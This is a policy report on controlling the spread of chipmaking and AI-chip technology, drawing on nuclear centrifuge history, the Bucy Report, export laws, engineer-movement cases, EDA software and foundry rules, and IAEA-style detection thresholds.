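The United States tried early to keep centrifuge technology from spreading. In 1954 it stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2015). By 1960 it had an understanding with its European allies to keep their centrifuge work secret.

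Gernot Zippe had already brought the most useful centrifuge design to the West from memory. As an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, he had worked on centrifuges and worked out how to make a reliable bearing. After his release in 1956, American officials persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. He described his machine in an unclassified report in 1960, and copies circulated for decades. The head of Iraq's programme later claimed that he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list.

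Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took more advanced centrifuge designs. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, and his job included translating documents. At the end of 1975 he went home with the designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan used both to build its enrichment plant, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

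Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that better secrecy would not have stopped the spread of centrifuges, despite what Khan's story suggests. He studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts thirteen of the twenty that had no outside help.

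The programmes could be very small. Australia's had three to six researchers in its first three years. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which used an older method, employed about 12,000 people.

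By contrast, the presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* finds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea couldn't make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Iraq began in 1987 with an old, published American design, and by early 1988 it was struggling to make the parts and run test machines, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. It turned to a foreign firm, H+H.

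These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kemp's sample includes industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden that never built a bomb, while the presentation concerns the states that governments most wanted to stop. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp also accepts that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and that this is hard. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back. Libya bought designs and parts from Khan but never enriched uranium on any useful scale. According to Jenkins, Kemp also thinks that controls can slow a programme and keep it from getting high-performance machines.

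Tacit knowledge should limit the spread of chipmaking more than it limited the spread of uranium enrichment. A centrifuge plant repeats one fairly simple machine many times, while a chip factory has to get a thousand different steps right on equipment from dozens of suppliers. A crude centrifuge also produces the same uranium as a good one, only more slowly, but a crude chip process produces slower chips that use more power, and rivals keep improving their chips.

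This protection weakens if a fixed level of ability is enough to be dangerous. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, used the kind of 7-nanometre process that SMIC can now run in China. A government with enough money could also accept poor yields. About 65 AI processors fit on a standard wafer, so at the 2% yield in the table above, each wafer would still produce about one working chip. Kemp's argument that ordinary manufacturing eventually catches up with an old secret could apply to such chips too, though perhaps over decades.

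Overconfidence in tacit knowledge as a barrier can let proliferation go unnoticed. In 1960 an American contractor, Union Carbide, judged that building a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult", according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. The company thought a country without much industry might need about eight years, with help. Yet the analyst Jeffrey Lewis, in a talk summarized by the Wilson Center, argued that Khan's customers escaped notice for so long because most Western experts considered centrifuges too complex for them until the mid-1990s.

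### The Bucy Report

American export controls in the early Cold War dealt mainly with products. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) argued for giving priority to know-how instead. It is usually called the Bucy Report after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired the task force. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, which include chips. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the solid-state panel.

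All four panels concluded that control of "design and manufacturing know-how" mattered more than anything else. A country that learns to make a product, instead of just buying it, can go on to make better ones, and the seller can't take that knowledge back. The task force also thought that engineers could rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking a finished product apart.

It ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, and the order turned out to match how actively the seller was involved.

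| Effectiveness | Ways of transferring technology |
|---|---|
| High | Turnkey factories; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchange with continuing contact; training in high-technology areas |
| Medium to high | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how |
| Low to medium | Documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
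| Low | Licences without know-how; product sales without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

The ranking rests on the panels' judgment, and the task force called it arbitrary, but it fits well with what happened in Taiwan. In the same year, 1976, the American company RCA licensed a chip process to a Taiwanese government laboratory and trained several dozen of the laboratory's engineers in the United States. Taiwan's chip industry grew out of that group. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC in 1987, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments.

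The task force rejected safeguards for know-how. The government had borrowed the idea from nuclear trade and applied it to exported computers. It sometimes had the seller keep staff on site and report monthly on how the customer used the machine. The task force doubted that sellers would report their own customers, and pointed out that no inspection could undo a transfer of knowledge. On the same reasoning, limb (c) has no exception for help given under safeguards.

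The task force wanted officials to control active teaching tightly and, in exchange, to let most product sales through quickly and "shorten drastically" the list of goods restricted by CoCom, the Western export-control group. Several members worked for companies that sold such products, so the advice also suited their employers.

U.S. officials added controls on knowledge without replacing the controls on products. Congress included know-how in the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the Pentagon drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, argues that this widened the system because officials had more trouble saying what was harmless. According to the study, a product often has an identifiable civilian or military buyer, but the knowledge behind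 it serves both. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington also pressed its partners to restrict personal computers.

### What today's laws cover

The Bucy task force identified two channels that officials had barely begun to monitor: American consultants working in communist countries, and citizens of communist countries training in the United States. American law now has a rule for each, in addition to its general licensing of technical data.

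The Export Administration Regulations require licences for "technology" as well as goods. The term means much the same as in the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, and includes information shared in conversation or seen on a factory tour. But for most entries on the control list, the licence requirement covers only information peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. A recipe for a leading-edge transistor would probably be covered, while general training in clean-room work would not.

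These regulations have a deemed-export rule like the one for nuclear technology. It applies according to the foreign employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become Canadian counts as Canadian. When the Commerce Department introduced its China chip controls in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from the new regional licence requirements, though older controls on technology remained. American chip companies employ many foreign engineers, and a stricter rule could have driven some of them to competitors abroad.

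The October 2022 limits on American support for advanced Chinese chip factories apply to US citizens, permanent residents and companies. They cover plants that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips beyond set thresholds. Because the rule depends on a person's legal status, an American can escape it by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, was an American citizen when the rule came in, but by 2025 his company listed him as Chinese.

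Taiwan's law is stricter because China shares its language and recruits its engineers directly. Under 2022 amendments to the National Security Act, anyone who steals or leaks a "national core key technology" for China or another foreign power faces up to 12 years in prison. The government's first list of these technologies, from December 2023, included chip processes at 14 nanometres and below. People who work on core technologies with substantial state funding need approval to travel to China, including for a time after they leave the job.

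South Korea has protected "national core technologies", including advanced memory processes, since its industrial technology law took effect in 2007. Owners must get approval to export a listed technology developed with state research money, and must notify the government about exports of other listed technologies. Leaking a listed technology abroad carries at least three years in prison. Since July 2025 prosecutors have had to show only that the suspect knew about the technology's use abroad, not that the suspect aimed to benefit a foreign user.

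All these laws work best against the copying of documents. If an engineer copies recipes, investigators can look for the files and a court can compare them with the originals. But an engineer who takes no files and recognizes the cause of a defect from experience is using general professional skill, which courts usually treat as the engineer's own. Tacit knowledge is hard to steal from a company's computers, but it is also hard to protect by law once the engineer who has it resigns.

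### What happened when engineers moved

Chinese foundries have hired staff from Taiwan for as long as they have existed. TSMC sued SMIC in 2003, alleging that it had recruited more than a hundred TSMC employees and used stolen trade secrets. SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million. It lost a second lawsuit before a California jury in 2009 and then agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC shares, but it kept the engineers and the factories.

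SMIC's most important recruit came later and apparently broke no law by joining. Liang Mong-song had led research teams at TSMC before moving to Samsung. A Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, and in 2017 he became joint head of SMIC. By the end of 2019, SMIC was making 14-nanometre chips. Liang submitted his resignation in 2020 but stayed. In his resignation letter, he claimed that his team had advanced from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, work that would normally take ten. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips did reach the market.

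Hiring experienced people isn't always enough. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan, recruited dozens of TSMC veterans and a former TSMC research chief to run a 14-nanometre factory. It ran out of money, dismissed its staff in 2021 and never produced a chip. It failed more because of its finances and management than because it lacked skills, which recalls Kemp's point about Libya.

Criminal cases have had mixed results. Engineers who left the Taiwanese branch of the American memory maker Micron took files to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that was developing memory for Fujian Jinhua in China. UMC pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020 and paid $60 million, but Jinhua was acquitted in 2024. By then the case mattered little to Jinhua's production, because the American government had restricted exports to the company in 2018 and American toolmakers had withdrawn their staff.

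In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison after prosecutors accused him of passing 18-nanometre memory technology to the Chinese company CXMT. In December 2025, prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer memory process. They said one former Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of process steps by hand, which leaves no trace in a company's download records. By then CXMT had become China's largest maker of working memory for computers, so the punishment came too late to stop the transfer.

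Taiwan's best-known recent case involved a Japanese company, not a Chinese one. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people over the alleged theft of trade secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. They sought up to 14 years in prison for the main defendant, a former TSMC engineer who had joined the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron, alleging that he wanted to help his new employer sell its etching machines. In December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. A supply agreement would put Taiwan and Japan on the same side, but their companies would still have commercial reasons to take each other's secrets.

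### China's EUV prototype

The most ambitious attempt to copy chipmaking technology targets EUV lithography. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The team completed it in early 2025, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor, according to Modern Diplomacy's account, *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The builders included former ASML engineers. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* adds that some worked under false names.

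The machine uses parts from older ASML systems and can generate the light it needs, but it hadn't produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The government wants chips from it by 2028, while the sources considered 2030 more realistic, according to TrendForce (2025). All of this comes from unnamed sources, and no outside engineer has published a test of the machine.

Producing the light is an early step. ASML needed nearly two decades to perfect its machines before they entered commercial use in 2019. The machine must also focus the light with extremely accurate mirrors, keep them clean and run for months with few stops, all of which takes practice. China's team has the advantage of knowing which approach succeeded, and some of its members worked on the original machines. The Bucy task force dismissed reverse engineering as rarely effective, but it was considering outsiders with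 a finished product, whereas former employees can explain why a part is shaped the way it is.

In July 2026, Reuters reported, citing a source, that China had started producing its own immersion machines, an older technology than EUV, but that its EUV system was still years from production. Chinese factories continued to buy many of ASML's less advanced machines, and China accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of the year.

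### What controls on knowledge cost researchers

The Bucy approach affected scientists within a few years. In August 1982, Pentagon objections led authors to withdraw about a hundred papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego, some just before it opened. That same year, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that open publication and universities accounted for very little of the damaging flow of technology to the Soviet Union. In 1985 a directive from President Reagan set the policy that fundamental research should stay unrestricted unless the government classifies it, a principle export law still follows.

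Restricting people can do more harm than restricting papers, because people tend to come under suspicion for their nationality. The US Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage, but also charged academics with failing to disclose ties to China. The department arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. It ended the programme in 2022, after many scientists and other critics complained that the programme treated researchers of Chinese origin as suspects.

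A worldwide version of limb (c) could also give governments a reason to stop engineers from leaving. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country. It allows restrictions that are necessary for national security, but a general ban on foreign employment for chip engineers would be hard to justify on that ground. A ban would also reduce what engineers could earn, since Chinese companies have often offered Taiwanese engineers two or three times their pay at home.

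Drafters could avoid much of this by applying limb (c) mainly to the top of the Bucy ranking. Building a turnkey factory, running a joint venture or training another company's staff takes months, involves contracts and payments, and is usually done by a company that a government can license. Published papers, lectures and ordinary job changes would stay unrestricted, so the rule still wouldn't stop engineers like Liang. For a small number of senior staff, governments could require employers to pay a full salary during a waiting period before they join a competitor abroad. A delay of a year or two would help in an industry that brings in a new process every two or three years, and the engineers wouldn't bear the cost.

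## Can chip design tools and designs be controlled?

Engineers design AI chips using software and files that other companies supply under written licences. Limb (c) of the illustrative clause would forbid those companies from helping a non-party. Governments can regulate a handful of software companies much more easily than thousands of engineers. But most of what these companies sell is data, which customers can copy once they receive it. Governments may therefore do better to check the orders that designers place with factories.

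### What a designer needs from other companies

Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German group Siemens dominate the supply of electronic design automation (EDA) software. They held about 80% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to Trend's *Američania sťažujú Číne vývoj AI čipov, stopli export špeciálneho softvéru*. Customers usually run the programs on their own servers, where a licence key unlocks them for a fixed term, often about three years.

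A supplier of chip design software can cut off a customer by refusing to issue the next license key. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, American rules of December 2024 clarified that export controls apply to these keys, so a supplier may need permission to issue one even if the customer already has the program. Keys can be forged, though. In 2017 Synopsys sued Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment, alleging that Ubiquiti's staff used counterfeit keys. A pirated copy keeps working for established manufacturing processes, but it gradually becomes less useful because suppliers revise their software for each new process.

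Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks, such as processor cores from the British company Arm, or the circuits that connect a processor to its memory from Synopsys or Cadence. Some blocks arrive as code, which the customer can adapt to any foundry. Others, especially those for very fast connections, are finished layouts that the supplier has tested on one foundry's process. The supplier can end the customer's right to use a block and stop supporting it, but can't remove the files. Export controls already affect this trade. The Financial Times reported in December 2022 that Arm had decided not to offer its fastest server cores to the Chinese company Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse licences.

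The foundry supplies a process design kit, a set of files containing the rules for drawing a chip the foundry can make, such as the minimum width of a wire, and models that predict how the chip's transistors will behave. Customers receive the kit under a confidentiality agreement. Each kit describes one process at one foundry, so an engineer couldn't use TSMC's files to prepare a chip for China's SMIC. A few foundries have published kits for processes of around 130 nanometres, which are far too old for AI chips.

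The designer then sends the finished layout file to the foundry. This file is as easy to copy as a model's weights, which run on any suitable computer, but it is useless without a factory that runs the process it was drawn for. A thief who stole the layout of Nvidia's H100 would have to take it to TSMC, which makes that chip for Nvidia. The code behind the layout would be more useful to the thief, because engineers with EDA software and months of work could use it to prepare a new layout for a different foundry.

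| | Main suppliers | How it reaches the user | What the supplier can withdraw later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Download, unlocked by a key | New keys, updates and support |
| Circuit blocks | Arm, Synopsys, Cadence | Code or layout files under licence | Permission to use them, support and new versions |
| Process design kit | The foundry | Files under a confidentiality agreement | Updates, and manufacturing itself |
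| Finished layout | The chip's designer | File sent to the foundry | Nothing, though the foundry can refuse the order |

### The control of August 2022

In August 2022 the United States announced that, from that October, exporters would need licences for EDA software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor's gate switches the current in a channel. The gate covers three sides of the channel in the older FinFET design and surrounds it completely in the newer one, which reduces leakage when transistors are very small. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls, had agreed on this control in December 2021, so it had wider support than most American chip rules.

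When the control began, no Chinese foundry could make gate-all-around chips in volume. It therefore affected mainly Chinese companies that wanted to design chips for Samsung or, later, TSMC to make. Software for older transistors, such as FinFETs, stayed available. In May 2025 Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, launched a processor of its own design with 19 billion transistors. TSMC made it on a 3-nanometre process that still used FinFETs, so the 2022 control didn't apply.

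The United States added export controls on three more software tools in December 2024, according to Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment*. Some of these tools make factory equipment more productive, which helps foundries more than chip designers.

### The order of May 2025

The United States went much further in May 2025, when it told EDA companies to stop supplying China without a licence. This was a response to Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. By early July it had reversed the order under a trade deal, according to Hawkins in *US lifts chip design software curbs on China in trade deal*. China promised faster approvals for mineral exports, and the United States also agreed to allow shipments of ethane and jet engines. Siemens restored full access for its Chinese customers, and Synopsys and Cadence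 began to do the same.

The order lasted only about six weeks, too short to show what a long embargo would do. Still, Synopsys said in September 2025 that the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China and hurt its sales of circuit blocks, though it also blamed problems at a large foundry customer.

Some American officials were relieved to trade away the control on EDA software, which they considered less important than the limits on Nvidia's chips. Others thought the software too important to bargain over. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, told Hawkins that the order would have dealt "a decisive blow" to Huawei's schedule for its next chips.

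Huawei's record casts some doubt on that prediction. It has needed a licence for American software since May 2019, yet in 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that it had designed and SMIC had made. It may have used old Western software, its own programs or both. An embargo would probably do more to hinder the design of chips for newer processes, which old versions of the software don't support, but Chinese companies would also need a foundry able to run those processes.

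Chinese substitutes for foreign EDA tools are improving from a low base. Huawei said in 2023 that it had worked with Chinese partners on EDA tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above. Empyrean, China's largest EDA company, is strong in software for analogue chips and display panels, but in 2025 it couldn't yet offer everything needed to design a large digital processor. That October, a subsidiary of SiCarrier, a Shenzhen equipment maker with ties to Huawei, introduced software for drawing circuits and laying out circuit boards, which is much simpler than laying out an advanced chip. Most claims about these products come from the companies that sell them, so it's hard to judge how close they were to foreign tools by 2026.

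According to Hawkins, the Western suppliers worried that Chinese customers would look for other sources even after the reversal restored access. A short embargo may therefore be worse for the country imposing it than a lasting embargo or none, because customers learn that they need an alternative and can keep using the best tools while they build one.

### RISC-V and AI-assisted design

Every processor is built to run a fixed set of basic instructions. Companies need a licence from Arm to use its set, but RISC-V is free for anyone to use. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing it in 2010. The organization that maintains the standard moved to Switzerland in 2020, partly because members feared American trade restrictions. In 2023, some members of Congress called for controls on American participation. Such controls could keep American engineers from contributing,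 but Chinese companies would still have the standard, which is already public.

RISC-V gives a country an alternative to Arm but provides only a small part of what it needs to make an AI chip. The standard specifies what a processor's instructions do, but engineers still have to design a circuit that carries them out quickly. Most of the arithmetic in an AI processor happens in specialized units, which its designer creates whether the chip uses Arm or RISC-V. The designer also needs EDA software, a memory connection and a foundry.

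AI could weaken a control on EDA software more directly. Google researchers reported in 2021 that their system had arranged the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job they said took engineers months. Other researchers have disputed how well it compares with human designers and existing software. Language models can write the code that describes a circuit and help programmers develop competing EDA software.

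Chinese developers would still need to know how accurately their software predicts the behaviour of a real chip. An error may appear only after the foundry has made a set of masks, which costs millions of dollars for an advanced process. Established suppliers check their programs against measurements from foundries, and a newcomer needs a foundry willing to provide them. SMIC can give Chinese developers measurements for its own processes, but not for TSMC's most advanced ones.

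### Huawei's chips from TSMC

Since 2020 the United States has barred foundries that use American technology from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor contained a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon inside a chip's package.

According to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), TSMC produced about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. The chairman cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for the value and says Huawei obtained millions of dies. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the United States put the company on its trade blacklist in January 2025. As of August 2026, TSMC still faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

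To get these dies, Huawei needed only an intermediary that TSMC would accept as a customer. It didn't have to copy EUV machines or build a better factory in China. Having the design file didn't mean TSMC knew what the chip was for or who would receive it.

### Presuming that a chip is controlled

In 2023 the US government told foundries to investigate orders for chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the export limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Foundries couldn't always tell from the design file whether a chip would exceed the limits, because their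 contracts might forbid them to read the file and a chip's performance is hard to judge from it.

The 2025 rule therefore puts the burden of proof on foundries and packaging companies. They must presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors such as FinFETs, is a controlled data-centre processor. The bureau based the test on the manufacturing process because the foundry knows it for certain, whatever the customer says.

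One way to overcome the presumption is to use a designer that the US government trusts. The original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Texas Instruments. A company could also count as "authorized" if it was headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, and neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. It also had to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry reported to the government every quarter.

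For other designers, the foundry could package the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. One of 24 approved packaging companies could do the same. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The rule estimates the number for each die with a simple formula:

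approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × area of the die

Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. A die of 250 square millimetres then has about 25 billion transistors, which is below the limit. But the rule counts all the dies in a package together, so a package with two of these dies has about 50 billion and is above the limit. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. A foundry can apply the formula without reading the customer's design, although the formula doesn't measure how well a chip runs AI.

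### A gap in the rule, and the changes of November 2026

The presumption determined how a foundry should classify a chip, but the worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that this had removed the requirement that made the foundry rule work. She warned that TSMC and others could again make advanced chips for unvetted middlemen in third countries.

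John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, called the law ambiguous and said that, as far as his committee knew, foundries were still following the rule. Neither letter identified a shipment that had reached China through the gap. In June 2026, two other senators, a Republican and a Democrat, raised the related problem that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could order custom chips from foundries, according to The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers supplying Chinese firms' overseas units* (2026).

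The rule of November 2026 closed the gap by requiring a licence for any destination if a controlled chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. It also removed the option of counting transistors for designers located in certain countries, or with an ultimate parent there. These countries include China, others that American export rules treat as higher risks, and the newly added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The National Law Review advises foundries to check a customer's location and its ultimate parent separately, since either can bring it under the rule.

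Chinese designers can't become approved or authorized. A Chinese phone company that orders an advanced processor from TSMC therefore appears to need an American licence, even if the chip has too few transistors to have needed one before. Holland & Knight also expects immediate disruption for companies in countries such as Israel, because they can't qualify as authorized and must already be on the approved list. Authorized status is temporary. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave authorized companies until 31 December to apply for approval, after which applicants may keep their authorized status for 180 days.

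Within days of the rule taking effect, TSMC reportedly held back several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked their status. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) traces the report to Nikkei Asia, whose source said the rule affected chips for phones, cars and other consumer products. TSMC hasn't confirmed the report. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) describes concern in South Korea that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies would lose business because they could no longer process some foreign designers' orders quickly.

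### Which control could a treaty copy?

Checks at the foundry are the most promising approach. Parties can't reliably stop people from copying a chip layout, but they can forbid their foundries to manufacture it for a non-party. Inspectors would have few places to watch because there are so few leading foundries. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would already be monitoring the plants that make AI chips, and could compare each order with the process used, the die size and the designer's identity.

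For this to work, limb (b) of the illustrative clause would need a small change so that it covers chips made *for* a non-party, wherever the foundry sends them. It now forbids supplying AI chips to a non-party without safeguards, but a foundry might deliver a non-party's chips to a packaging plant or a front company in a party state. Sophgo's orders also show that a declaration from the customer isn't enough. Someone would have to find out who owns the design company, who pays for the work and where the finished chips go.

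A treaty would also need a fairer way to approve designers. American officials currently decide which of the world's chip companies can use a foundry in Taiwan without a licence, and their system gives established companies a large advantage over new ones. An international body could instead publish its criteria, set a deadline for decisions and hear appeals. It could also keep the exemption for chips below a transistor limit, so that a start-up making processors for televisions wouldn't have to wait for approval. But inspectors would need to check the transistor count after packaging, because several dies that are each under the limit can be combined into a product that exceeds it.

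EDA software would be a weaker place to put the main control. Engineers use it to design everything from Nvidia's processors to simple parts that regulate power, as Hawkins notes. The version of the draft treaty published with If Anyone Builds It bars parties from providing "controlled tools" for banned research, but its article on research doesn't define the term. If it covered EDA software, suppliers would have to know which customers were designing forbidden chips, even though customers do that work on their own servers. Suppliers could still refuse new keys and updates to a company that inspectors had caught breaking the rules. Because the software expires, this would give the parties some influence after delivery, as servicing chipmaking machines does.

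Checks at foundries in member countries cannot stop a country outside the agreement from manufacturing its own designs at home. If China stayed out, the checks would deny Huawei better factories and additional supply, but Huawei could still get the chips that SMIC can make.

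## How would a forbidden transfer be found and punished?

Foundry checks and export licences work only if someone notices when a company or a government evades them. Nuclear inspectors, who have the most developed method for detecting evasion, decide in advance how much missing material would matter and how quickly they must detect the loss.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA's threshold is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. The time allowed for detection depends on how close the material already is to a weapon. The agency measures this by estimating a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts if it had already built the workshops and tested the process.

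| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors should detect a loss of nuclear material in about the time needed to turn it into bomb components, according to guidance quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group. They may take longer in a country where the International Atomic Energy Agency has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

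To look for a loss, a plant's operator draws up a balance, and inspectors check it with their own measurements:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result is rarely zero because of measurement error. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%. An apparent loss of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could then be due entirely to error. This is one reason inspectors also use cameras and seals, and check stocks during the year as well as at the end.

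A material balance works for declared material because inspectors know what should be there, but it can't reveal a plant that the state never declared. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and inspectors established the breach afterwards. Knowledge is even harder to account for, because nothing goes missing when an engineer teaches someone a process.

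No inspectors check compliance with Article I of the NPT, and the five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their facilities to open to inspection. Evidence that one of them has helped another country therefore tends to come from the recipient, sometimes decades later. After Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, it handed over bomb drawings with Chinese text that it had bought from Khan's network. Western analysts believe China had given the design to Pakistan some twenty years earlier, before China joined the treaty.

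### A significant quantity of chips

Treaty drafters could define a significant quantity of AI chips as the number that could finish a forbidden training run before inspectors were likely to find them. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so

days needed = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of H100s × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

| Diverted H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's ban | 10²⁶ FLOP, the former US threshold for weights |
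|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

Under the draft treaty, inspectors would have about as long to find 1,000 missing H100s as they now have to find 8 kilograms of plutonium metal. Like the nuclear figures, this estimate assumes that the buyer already has everything else needed, including a data centre, the data and people who can manage the training run.

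A thief can copy model weights in minutes, which leaves hardly any time to detect the transfer and respond. Chipmaking machines allow much more time, because a factory needs months to install them and often longer to reach an acceptable yield.

### Who would notice?

| Transfer | What it leaves behind | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unusual outgoing traffic, access logs; after open release, the public file | The owner's security staff; after release, anyone |
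| AI chips | Sales and customs records, serial numbers, electricity use, requests for repairs | Makers of chips and servers, customs officers, data-centre operators |
| Chipmaking machines | Heavy freight, installation crews, orders for spare parts | The manufacturer and its engineers |
| Know-how | Contracts, travel, job changes, and eventually better products | Employers and former colleagues |
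| Chip designs | Downloads, licence keys, orders for masks and wafers | Software suppliers and foundries |

Most of these witnesses work for the company that made the sale, so they may have little reason to report it. In July 2025 Cadence, which supplies chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay about $140 million over sales of its design tools to a Chinese military university. According to the US Justice Department, staff at its Chinese subsidiary had hidden the customer's real identity from Cadence's compliance officers. In the Huawei case, outside analysts discovered TSMC's silicon by taking apart a finished processor.

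Transfers of chips leave the best public evidence. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes one source, records of purchases. Serial numbers are another. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* summarizes how Bloomberg traced 22 Dell servers containing Nvidia H800s that Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore, had bought. Bloomberg found documents submitted to the Chinese authorities that placed the servers with a company in Shanghai, then checked the serial numbers with someone familiar with Dell's sale.

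It is still unclear how the servers reached Shanghai. Dell says it stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about diversion. Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive that month on charges of defrauding server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing.

### Estimates of smuggling into China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has twice tried to estimate the size of this trade. It first forecast that buyers linked to China could smuggle between thousands and tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried, after examining where buyers could secretly obtain chips, how they could transport them, and how closely exporters and officials were checking (CNAS, 2023). The researchers thought the number should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds, well below what a single AI laboratory needs.

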